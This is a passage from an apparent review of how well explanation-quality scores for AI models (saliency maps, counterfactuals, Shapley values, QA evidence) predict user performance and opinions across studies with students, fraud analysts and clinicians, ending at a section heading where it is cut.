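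Colin and colleagues explain the result by noting that a saliency map shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, but not what about those parts mattered. If a model separates two species by ear shape, a correct map highlights the ears of both, and the viewer has to work out which shape goes with which species. People can do this when the difference is between snow and grass, but it is much harder when the ears look nearly the same.

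### Seven scores and three methods

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested more kinds of score. They showed 166 graduates in information or communication technology maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs from one ImageNet class with their maps. Participants estimated what percentage of photographs in that class the classifier, ResNet50, labels correctly, then predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

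With Grad-CAM, people's estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, significantly less than with guided backpropagation (20.3) or LIME (21.3). People also got 37% of the six-photograph predictions wrong with Grad-CAM, compared with about 39% with guided backpropagation and 40% with LIME, but only the difference from LIME was significant. Random guessing would get 50% wrong. Every group saw maps, so the study can't show whether any of the maps was better than no map.

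Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven scores, and Grad-CAM on two. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues predicted that people would also do best with guided backpropagation.

They then tested, within each group, whether people's estimates were closer to the truth for classes whose maps scored better. Besides deletion and insertion, they used two compactness scores and the share of the map that falls inside a box around the object. They also used monotonicity (whether the model's probability rises in step with the map's values as pixels are added back) and sensitivity (how much a map changes when the image changes slightly; less is better). The table lists the groups with a significant association.

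| Score | Method with the best score | Better scores, better estimates | Better scores, worse estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation, LIME | None |
| Insertion | Grad-CAM | None | LIME |
| Monotonicity | Guided backpropagation | None | Guided backpropagation |
| Compactness (entropy) | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
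| Compactness (sparseness) | Grad-CAM | None | Guided backpropagation, LIME |
| Sensitivity | LIME | None | Grad-CAM, LIME |
| Share inside the box | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | None |

Five associations were in the expected direction and seven were in the opposite direction. Deletion and the share inside the box were the only scores with no associations in the opposite direction. This is the best evidence in the four studies that a better deletion score is associated with better user performance, but the effect is small. An improvement in deletion score as large as the gap between RISE and LIME on ImageNet was associated with estimates about 0.6 points closer to the truth for guided backpropagation and 0.3 points closer for LIME.

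The significance tests probably overstate the evidence for associations in both directions. Each score had only one value per class, so each test rests on just 12 classes. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, and some classes may have been easier to judge for reasons unrelated to the maps. For instance, if people give similar estimates for every class, they will look more accurate on classes where the classifier's true accuracy is close to their usual guess.

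A simpler possibility is that Kares and colleagues read the sparseness score in the wrong direction. They treated lower values as better, but researchers often define sparseness so that a higher value means a more compact map. If the study used that definition, the two associations for sparseness would switch to the expected direction. That reversal could also explain why the two compactness scores ranked the three methods in exactly opposite orders.

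### Differences in appearance as well as correctness

Correctness may still help users despite the weak link between scores and performance, because the methods compared in these studies also differ in other ways. Grad-CAM maps show smooth blobs, guided backpropagation maps show edges, and LIME maps show whole patches. In the study by Kares and colleagues, the photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the guided backpropagation maps. The researchers put the original photograph above every map to reduce the effect of this difference, but they acknowledge that the backgrounds could partly explain why people did best with Grad-CAM.

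Suppose that accuracy depends on both a map's correctness C and its legibility L, meaning how easily people can read it. The gap between two methods is then

difference in accuracy = b × (difference in C) + g × (difference in L),

where b and g are how much each property helps. In an invented case, one method is more correct, which is worth 2 points of accuracy, but its maps are speckled, which costs 4 points. People do 2 points worse with the more correct method even though correctness helps them. Another pair of methods could show the reverse, with a clear layout making correctness look more helpful than it is. The experiment on time series avoided this problem by varying only correctness.

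A gap in scores can also be too small to explain a difference in user performance. In the study by Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM and LIME had nearly the same deletion scores (0.1273 and 0.1277), yet people's estimates were 3.2 points worse with LIME. Guided backpropagation had a far better (lower) score of 0.0687, but people still did worse with it than with Grad-CAM. Small gaps may also disappear when the scoring procedure changes, such as how finely the image is divided or whether the score tracks the predicted or the true class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists both choices as affecting these scores.

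Each study also compared only two to six methods, so a score could match or miss the human ranking by chance. Researchers had often chosen methods that already looked promising. Nguyen and colleagues tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. Leaving out the worst maps narrows the range of quality, which makes a relationship between quality and user performance harder to detect.

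### Tasks that people can do without a map

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found no convincing evidence that the maps help people with simple image classification. People can often recognize what is in a photograph without a map, and in those cases a better map can't help them. Harder images didn't solve this problem, because people who can't tell two dog breeds apart usually need to know what to look for, not just where to look. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias in the model, which fits the husky result.

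Müller also found that the quality of maps from a given method had surprisingly little effect on users' performance. In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces about equally well with normal and distorted maps. But most of these studies counted a map as poor if it highlighted areas that people consider irrelevant, so this finding provides little evidence about how a map's correctness affects performance.

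Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether people with machine learning experience could use maps designed to reveal the answer. In one task, participants judged which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. They were right 67.8% of the time without maps and 75.6% with them (p = .25). In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change the model's output, and were right 56.9% of the time without maps and 68.1% with them (p = .17). Neither gain was statistically significant, but the study was small, so gains of this size could be real. Participants interpreted the maps in widely different ways, even though the researchers had drawn them by simple rules.

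## Studies that compare scores with users' opinions

The image studies measured how well people did a task. Other researchers have compared explanation scores with people's opinions of the explanations. Opinions are easier to collect than task results because they don't require a task with right and wrong answers. But agreement between scores and opinions is evidence of user benefit only if people can tell which explanations help them.

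### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to each rate 12 of 85 counterfactual explanations, so every explanation got about 24 sets of ratings. The explanations came from models that predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person falls into, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each explanation showed the original case next to a changed version that the model classified differently. Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. These five ratings were correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into an overall rating.

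They compared these ratings with seven scores:

- Sparsity is the number of features that the counterfactual changes.
- Proximity is the total size of the change.
- Closeness is the distance from the changed case to similar cases in the training data.
- Diversity is how unrelated the changed features are to each other.
- The oracle score is higher when two separately trained models both put the changed case in the new class.
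- Completeness looks at the model's five most important features and gives the share of their importance that belongs to features the counterfactual changes.
- The trust score, despite its name, doesn't involve anyone's trust. It is

trust score = d_other / d_new,

where d_new is the average distance from the changed case to its nearest training examples in the new class, and d_other is the same distance for the nearest other class. A high value means that the changed case resembles real members of its new class.

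Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating (r = .307, p = .004). It accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Some of those small correlations combine opposite patterns from different datasets. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness had negative correlations with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). In the weight-category dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness had positive ones (0.37 to 0.52). In the heart disease dataset, no correlations were significant. Some of these results may be due to chance. Seven scores, six ratings and three datasets make 126 correlations, and about six of them would be significant even if the scores and ratings were unrelated.

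The direction of these correlations is unclear. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a higher number is a worse rating, and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scale. Yet they interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which would be right only if higher numbers were better. The average ratings suggest that they didn't reverse the scale, at least for the averages. Understandability had the lowest average of the five, 1.87, which would mean that people found the explanations fairly easy to understand on the original scale, but hard to understand on a reversed one. If the correlations also used the original scale, people gave worse ratings to explanations with higher trust scores. Reversing the scale would not change the strength of each correlation or the finding that the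 signs differ between datasets.

The researchers also tried to predict ratings from every possible combination of the seven scores. They fitted a statistical model to four-fifths of the explanations, predicted the ratings of the rest, and repeated this until they had a prediction for each explanation. The measure of success was

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is an actual rating, ŷ the predicted rating and ȳ the average rating. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing the average every time. A negative value means that they are worse than guessing the average, which can happen when a model learns chance patterns that don't hold for new explanations. Linear models averaged −1.25, so their squared errors were about 2.25 times as large as those from guessing the average. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but still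 averaged −0.47.

The highest value that Liedeker and colleagues highlight is 0.33, for a random forest that predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations from three scores. This was the best of 127 combinations, so it probably overstates how well those scores would predict new ratings. Using more than three or four scores made the predictions worse, but with only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, this could have happened even if each extra score contained some useful information.

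The study was also too small to reliably detect correlations within a dataset unless they were large. It had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50. The researchers reasonably reply that a score with a weaker correlation would be a poor substitute for asking people. But all the explanations came from one method, which is designed to find small and plausible changes, and the overall ratings varied little (a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale). A study that included clearly bad counterfactuals might find a stronger correlation.

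One reason for a weak link between scores and users' opinions is that people may judge the size of a change differently from how a formula calculates it. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) points out that proximity can fail to reflect how much effort users think a change would take. For example, a formula could treat moving to a new city and closing a credit card as equally large changes.

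### Agreement with evidence that people chose

Schuff and colleagues studied scores that compare an explanation with one that people have chosen. They used HotpotQA, a public ranking of systems that answer questions from extracts of ten Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support each answer. People had already marked the sentences they considered relevant. The score for an explanation is

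F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the system's sentences that people also marked, and R is the share of the marked sentences that the system selected. HotpotQA ranks systems by joint F1, which combines these shares with similar ones for the answer itself. F1 is not a correctness score, because a system can select the same sentences as people without having used them.

In the study, 75 people rated ten real systems and five artificial ones that the researchers had made for comparison. Each system had five raters, who each saw 25 of its answers. They rated, among other things, how much the explanation helped them decide whether an answer was correct and how well it showed where the answer came from. The researchers compared scores with ratings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 if two measures rank items in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Most of the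 correlations were below 0.5. Joint F1 correlated moderately with how well people understood where an answer came from.

People rated very bad explanations much lower than good ones. When an artificial system gave correct answers but supported them with random sentences, people rated the explanations 2.4 out of 7 for helping them judge the answer. With the sentences that annotators had marked, the rating was 6.2. But nine of the ten real systems were rated between 5.6 and 6.3, with no clear relationship to joint F1, a correctness score. The real system with the best joint F1 (0.77) was rated 6.2, while one with a joint F1 of 0.59 was rated 6.3.

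Schuff and colleagues emphasize that the human-marked sentences ranked first on joint F1 but tied for ninth on usability. The marked sentences scored slightly lower on usability than a system that showed every sentence from all ten extracts (83.3 against 85.8 out of 100). However, people found the marked sentences more helpful for judging answers (6.2 against 5.6). Each system had five raters, so a small difference on either measure is weak evidence.

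The link between joint F1 and ratings also seemed to weaken as developers competed on the score. When the researchers compared systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlations fell from moderately positive to low or negative over about three years. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law. But there were only ten real systems over that period, so each 12-month window contained only a few. The correlation could also have fallen because later systems had more similar scores, even if nobody had found a way to raise F1 without improving explanations.

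Studies of written explanations have also found weak links. Schuff and colleagues cite two that compared human ratings with scores for similarity to a human-written text. The best average correlation for any score was 0.29 in one study and 0.39 in the other. In the second study, two different human ratings correlated at 0.82, so noisy ratings probably weren't the main reason for the weak link.

An earlier experiment on HotpotQA came closer to measuring whether explanations help users. In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) had 40 people judge whether systems' answers were right. Two new systems, designed to link answers more closely to explanations, had slightly lower joint F1 than an older one (50.7% and 49.7%, compared with 52.5%). Yet the share of correct judgments was 9.2% and 10.8% higher with the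 new systems. Joint F1 gives credit to some explanations that users can't check, such as one that includes a relevant sentence but leaves out the sentence containing the answer.

Two other scores matched users' behavior better. One measures how often the answer changes when the researchers remove sentences the system selected, much like a deletion score. The other measures how often the answer appears in the selected sentences. Systems that did better on these scores also led people to accept fewer wrong answers. But with only three systems, even a random score has a one-in-six chance of ranking them in the right order, and the researchers compared 19 scores with ten measures of what users did. These two scores are worth testing on more systems, but the result is weak evidence that they predict whether explanations help users.

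### Whether people know which explanations help them

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared people's ratings of explanations with how much the explanations helped them predict a model's outputs. The study tested 32 students on movie reviews, which a model classified as positive or negative, and census records, from which a model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000. Students predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The model was right on half of the inputs, so students couldn't predict its outputs well just by knowing the right answers. Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output.

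The study used five kinds of explanation. LIME lists important features, and Anchor gives a rule that is usually enough to produce the same output. The prototype method shows a similar training example, and the decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The fifth combines the other four.

| Method | Rating, reviews | Change in accuracy, reviews (points) | Rating, income | Change in accuracy, income (points) |
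|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Combination | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |

LIME had the highest rating for the income data and was the only method with a significant gain (p = .014). But the combination had the second-highest rating and barely helped. The other gains are too uncertain to rank the methods with much confidence.

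Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students were more likely to predict the model correctly when they had rated the explanation higher. For reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points. For income, it was −2.6 to +5.3. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a link. If each extra point on the scale added 5 percentage points, which is within both intervals, accuracy would be about 30 points higher for an explanation rated 7 than for one rated 1.

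Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found a clearer mismatch, this time in decisions. People looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, gave advice and explained it with either four photographs of meals that it considered similar or a list of the main ingredients that it had recognized. Each person saw both kinds of explanation.

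Most people preferred the ingredient lists to the similar photographs (63%), trusted them more (65%) and found them more helpful (68%). But when the AI was wrong, people made the right decision 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists (p = .01). When the AI was right, they did so 78% of the time with the photographs and 81% with the lists, which was not a significant difference. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly either, so the photographs mainly helped people avoid relying too much on the AI. Buçinca and colleagues report getting the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

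In a separate experiment, 183 people did a simplified task in which they predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. This time, 62% preferred the photographs. Participants were 64% accurate with both kinds of explanation, so the simplified task gave no indication that the photographs would help people catch the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can follow its advice without doing so. Forward simulation is a similar task, so explanations that help people predict a model may not help them make decisions.

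People may not notice that an explanation contains no useful information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with an AI that recommended moves. Some participants got real explanations, for example that a pawn move attacks the king and a rook at once. Others got placebo explanations, for example that the move was the most advantageous. Participants who got real explanations did better on later puzzles (p = .024), but satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. Only 67 people in these two groups answered the survey, so it could have missed a modest difference.

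A larger study by the same team, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), had a similar result. Its 189 participants learned to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. People given real explanations made smaller errors in a later test than people given placebos (p = .0025), though both groups were equally satisfied. Both studies tested whether explanations teach a task, not whether they help people understand a model. But Baer and colleagues' time series experiment also found that ratings were a poor guide to how well people understood a simulated AI.

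### What a weak link with opinions says about benefit

If opinions are a poor guide to benefit, a score that fails to predict opinions could still predict benefit. Suppose that a score has a correlation of r₁ with opinions, and opinions have a correlation of r₂ with benefit. The correlation between the score and benefit can then be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If scores correlate at 0.3 with opinions, and opinions correlate at 0.3 with benefit, the correlation between scores and benefit could be almost anything, from −0.82 to 1. If opinions were an excellent guide to benefit (r₂ = 0.9), a score that correlated at only 0.3 with opinions could still correlate at up to 0.69 with benefit. By the same formula, a score that closely matched opinions could be a poor guide to benefit.

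Some disagreement between correctness scores and users' opinions is desirable, because people may give a low rating to an accurate explanation that highlights the road instead of the car. Disagreement is harder to justify for scores such as sparsity and proximity, because researchers defend these scores partly by claiming that people find small changes easier to understand. If that claim is right, people should rate explanations with smaller changes as easier to understand, but Liedeker and colleagues found no consistent sign that they do. People can still benefit from a small change without noticing, as players of the alien-feeding game apparently did.

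Opinions still matter when people are free to ignore an explanation. Schuff and colleagues argue that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. A developer who wants to know whether customers will read an explanation should therefore ask them, because none of the scores in these studies reliably predicts the answer.

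## Tests with professional analysts on real cases

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, crowd workers or other volunteers. Professionals may use explanations differently because they know what to look for. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared explanation scores with people's decisions in a setting closer to real work. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with help from a model. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

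Only five of the study's 37 participants were fraud analysts, and only one of its five datasets, a sample of card payments, came from a real fraud-detection system. The other four were public datasets on pregnancy risk, income and credit.

### Eight versions of the same explanation

All the explanations were Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features. The method imagines revealing the features to the model one at a time and credits each feature with the change in output when it appears. Because the change can depend on what the model already knows, a feature's Shapley value is its average over every possible order:

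φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only the features in S.

A hypothetical fraud model uses two features, the amount of a payment and its country. Its expected output is 0.10 with neither known, 0.30 with only the amount, 0.20 with only the country and 0.60 with both. The amount adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.20 for the country. The two values add up to the rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

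Most models can't run with a feature missing, so something has to stand in for it. The eight variants differ in what they use:

- Zero baseline: the value zero.
- Mean baseline: the feature's average.
- Uniform: random values from across the feature's range.
- Marginal: values from a random real case, with all the missing features taken from the same case.
- Joint-marginal: values from real cases, with each missing feature drawn separately.
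- Conditional: values from real cases that resemble this one on the known features.
- Counterfactual: values from altered cases that give a different output.
- Filtered conditional: values from real cases whose outputs fall within a chosen range.

This choice can change an explanation greatly. If a model adds 0.01 to a risk score for each year of age, a 70-year-old's age contributes 0.70 with a zero baseline, but only 0.20 with a mean baseline if the average age is 50. Drawing features separately can also create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The conditional variant avoids most of these, but it can credit a feature the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses.

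### One approximation for every variant

An exact calculation needs the expected output for every combination of known and missing features. The payment data had 54 features, which gives about 18 quadrillion combinations. Existing software takes various shortcuts, which could themselves cause differences between two variants' results. To avoid this, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network to estimate all eight variants quickly.

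They checked the estimates against a slower, more accurate calculation and concluded that approximation errors did not cause the differences between variants. This conclusion is convincing for six variants, where the two calculations agreed on the most important feature 80% to 90% of the time. But they agreed only 63% of the time for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual one, so participants may have been reacting partly to approximation errors in those two.

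Every variant used the same screen layout, which showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short automatic reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants could also look up the case's other features. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. Each person reviewed cases with different variants, without knowing which variant they were seeing, and some cases had no explanation.

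### How the researchers estimated the effects

Some cases are harder than others, and some people are better at the task. The researchers therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each variant while allowing for such differences. For accuracy, it has roughly this form:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b + c + u,

where p is the chance of a correct decision, a is a constant, b is the effect of the variant, c covers measured factors such as the dataset and the error in the model's score, and u allows for lasting differences between groups of reviews, such as those by different people. The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects (b and c) with random ones (u).

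The odds of an outcome with probability p are p / (1 − p). An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, if people call 60% of explanations clear, the odds are 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.57 would lower those odds to about 0.86, meaning that people would call about 46% of explanations clear. In the table, the odds ratios for confidence and accuracy compare each variant with no explanation, while those for clarity compare each variant with the average explanation.

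| Variant | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Average sparsity rank (1 is sparsest) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 3.97 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 4.39 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 5.25 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.40 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
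| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.98 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 5.68 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 5.17 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 2.15 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The deletion score here measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed, rather than how fast its probability falls. The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the worst clarity rating. The filtered conditional variant had the best insertion and sparsity scores but the second-worst clarity rating. The joint-marginal variant was rated clearest but tied for the lowest insertion score.

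No variant reliably improved accuracy. The mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual variants each raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The filtered conditional variant had a smaller effect, which was also just statistically significant by the usual standard, based on its published standard error.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues estimate that the zero baseline, the variant with the best deletion score, made a typical review about 16% longer than one without an explanation (95% confidence interval roughly 7% to 26%). This seems to conflict with their conclusion that the choice of variant had no meaningful effect on review time.

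### Are scores and usefulness decoupled?

The researchers describe their result as a "decoupling" of scores from usefulness to people. The variant averages suggest a stronger result for clarity, because better-scoring variants tended to be more confusing. Across the eight variants, the correlation between insertion score and clarity is about −0.7. Eight variants are too few to establish a general rule, and the scores varied a lot between datasets and models.

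The researchers also tested, case by case, whether an explanation's scores predicted how people would rate it. They found no positive association between the standard scores and either clarity or confidence. But this test did not include accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people make better decisions with higher-scoring explanations.

The accuracy results can't answer that question either. For the zero baseline, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.71 to 1.52. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with this variant could be from 74% to 86%. A gain or loss of five points would matter to a bank, and this study could easily have missed it. The accuracy estimates for the eight variants also differ by little more than chance would produce. Scores can't predict which variant helps most if the variants all help equally, or if the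 study is too small to tell them apart.

The display may also have weakened any link between the scores and how much the explanations helped. The researchers computed the scores from the attributions for all the features, but people saw only the top four. Sparse and dense explanations both appeared as four bars, so sparsity couldn't reduce how much people had to read. The study is a fair test of these scores for tools that show a short list, as many do, but it provides little evidence about the benefits of sparsity itself.

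Another problem with the sparsity finding is that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues may have interpreted it backwards. They report that sparsity was negatively associated with confidence and take this as evidence against the idea that sparse explanations are easier to understand. But their measure, the L1/L2 ratio, is lower for sparser explanations. If they analyzed the ratio unchanged, the negative association means that people were more confident with sparser explanations. They don't mention reversing the ratio. The averages for the eight variants don't resolve this, because sparsity and confidence are only weakly correlated across them.

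The researchers also see the rise in confidence as a risk of overreliance, but they don't report whether people followed the model's wrong advice more often when they saw an explanation.

### Fraud analysts and a more realistic task

Two earlier experiments used only professional analysts. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model had given all of these payments risk scores in the uncertain range, where a person would normally decide. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed six features.

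Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, the same retailer and different payments for each analyst. This was a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, whose staff had also run the first study. The researchers made several changes:

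- They used the real fraud rate of 15% for such payments, where the first study had selected payments so that half were fraudulent.
- They let analysts pass suspicious payments to a senior colleague.
- They used 500 payments for each condition, up from 200 or 300.
- They added two placebo explanations. One listed random features and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

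They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue as the main outcome. With the costs they chose, it works out to

share of revenue lost = (0.8 × B + 3 × M) / (4 × L),

where B is the value of legitimate payments that analysts blocked, M the value of fraudulent payments they approved and L the value of all legitimate payments. The 4 counts each sale plus the customer's expected future purchases, worth three times as much. The 0.8 reflects that many blocked customers pay another way or come back later.

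If 15 of 100 equally large payments are fraudulent, an analyst who blocks ten legitimate payments is 90% accurate and loses 2.4% of revenue, while one who approves ten fraudulent payments is equally accurate but loses 8.8%. In the same example, approving every payment would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts' accuracy in any condition, but would lose 13.2%.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per decision, second study |
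|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With random features | n/a | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | n/a | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate (p = .08, which the researchers counted as significant), and explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made analysts more accurate (p = .03), and explanations did not improve accuracy further. Explanations also slowed analysts down compared with the score alone (p = .03 for the three real methods combined).

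In the second study, showing analysts the model's score raised their accuracy by 5.6 points but barely changed the revenue lost. The accuracy gain came mostly from fewer false alarms, which add little to lost revenue under the formula used. Explanations did not improve either measure.

The two studies conflict less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the first study found a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so it may have been due to chance. The artificial fraud rate could also have affected the results, as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, because analysts who expect most payments to be legitimate will miss a lot of fraud when half are fraudulent. The second study changed so many things at once that it can't show which one mattered.

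Neither study compared correctness scores with performance, but the placebos are a strong test of whether correctness matters for this task. These lists of random features would do badly on any sensible correctness score, yet analysts didn't perform measurably worse with them than with real explanations. They were less confident with the placebos, though, and rated the information on the screen as poorer. In the first study, analysts' accuracy also didn't differ significantly between LIME and TreeInterpreter, even though the two methods had only 23.5% of their listed features in common.

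With 500 payments in each condition, the test could easily have missed a true difference of four or five points in accuracy. Analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the three real methods. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so this drop could be due to chance, but it would be serious if it were real. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order and got no feedback on their decisions, so they had little opportunity to learn how to use the explanations.

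Interviews with the analysts suggest why better attributions might not help. One stopped using explanations that didn't make sense, while another checked each one carefully, which took time. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data, and a record of how accurate past explanations had been. The explanations mostly pointed to data already on the screen, so experienced analysts got little from them that they couldn't find themselves.

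### Clinicians

Medicine has many more studies with professionals. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images, 34 of which directly measured effects on clinicians' decisions. They classed 23 of those 34 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. They rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias, largely because most of the studies involved few clinicians.

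The count of positive results also overstates what explanations contributed, because some studies compared AI plus explanations with no AI at all. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumors from 25 MRI scans each. Ud Din and colleagues count this study as positive. They report that accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when a heatmap explanation was added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The AI alone was 88.0% accurate.

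An earlier paper on the same task, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), proposed computed scores for heatmaps, based partly on how neurosurgeons interpret scans. Six neurosurgeons also rated how well heatmaps matched their judgment. But the later study measured performance with only one heatmap method, so the two papers together can't show whether better-scoring heatmaps lead to better grading.

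Explanations sometimes help clinicians. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports a significant improvement over the AI's predictions alone. In one part of the study, dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each diagnosis, rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. By contrast, Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in a working emergency department where 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after receiving an accurate AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps.

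*Fool Me Once?* (2024) examined how the correctness of explanations affects the reading of chest X-rays. Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for clinical correctness. The researchers distinguish this from faithfulness to the model, so the rating is closer to the correctness tested in the bird and architecture experiments than to what a deletion score measures.

One clinical study, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, reports both heatmap scores and clinicians' performance. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The heatmaps had an average overlap of 0.72 with tumor outlines drawn by radiologists, and the most important pixel fell in the right place 91% of the time. The scores and the accuracy are both good, but the study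 tested only one heatmap method, so it can't show whether a lower-scoring one would have helped less. The radiologists had also already seen every image once before they saw the heatmaps, which could account for some of the gain.

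## Explanations written by language models, and models used in place of readers

The analysts and clinicians in these studies mostly saw bar charts, lists of features and heatmaps. A language model can also explain an answer in ordinary sentences. Deletion and overlap scores don't suit such explanations, which usually don't rank features or highlight a region. Researchers have instead asked whether a written explanation lets a reader predict what the model will do. That reader is now often another language model. Since no person takes part in those tests, the result is an explanation score.

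### Predicting answers to changed questions

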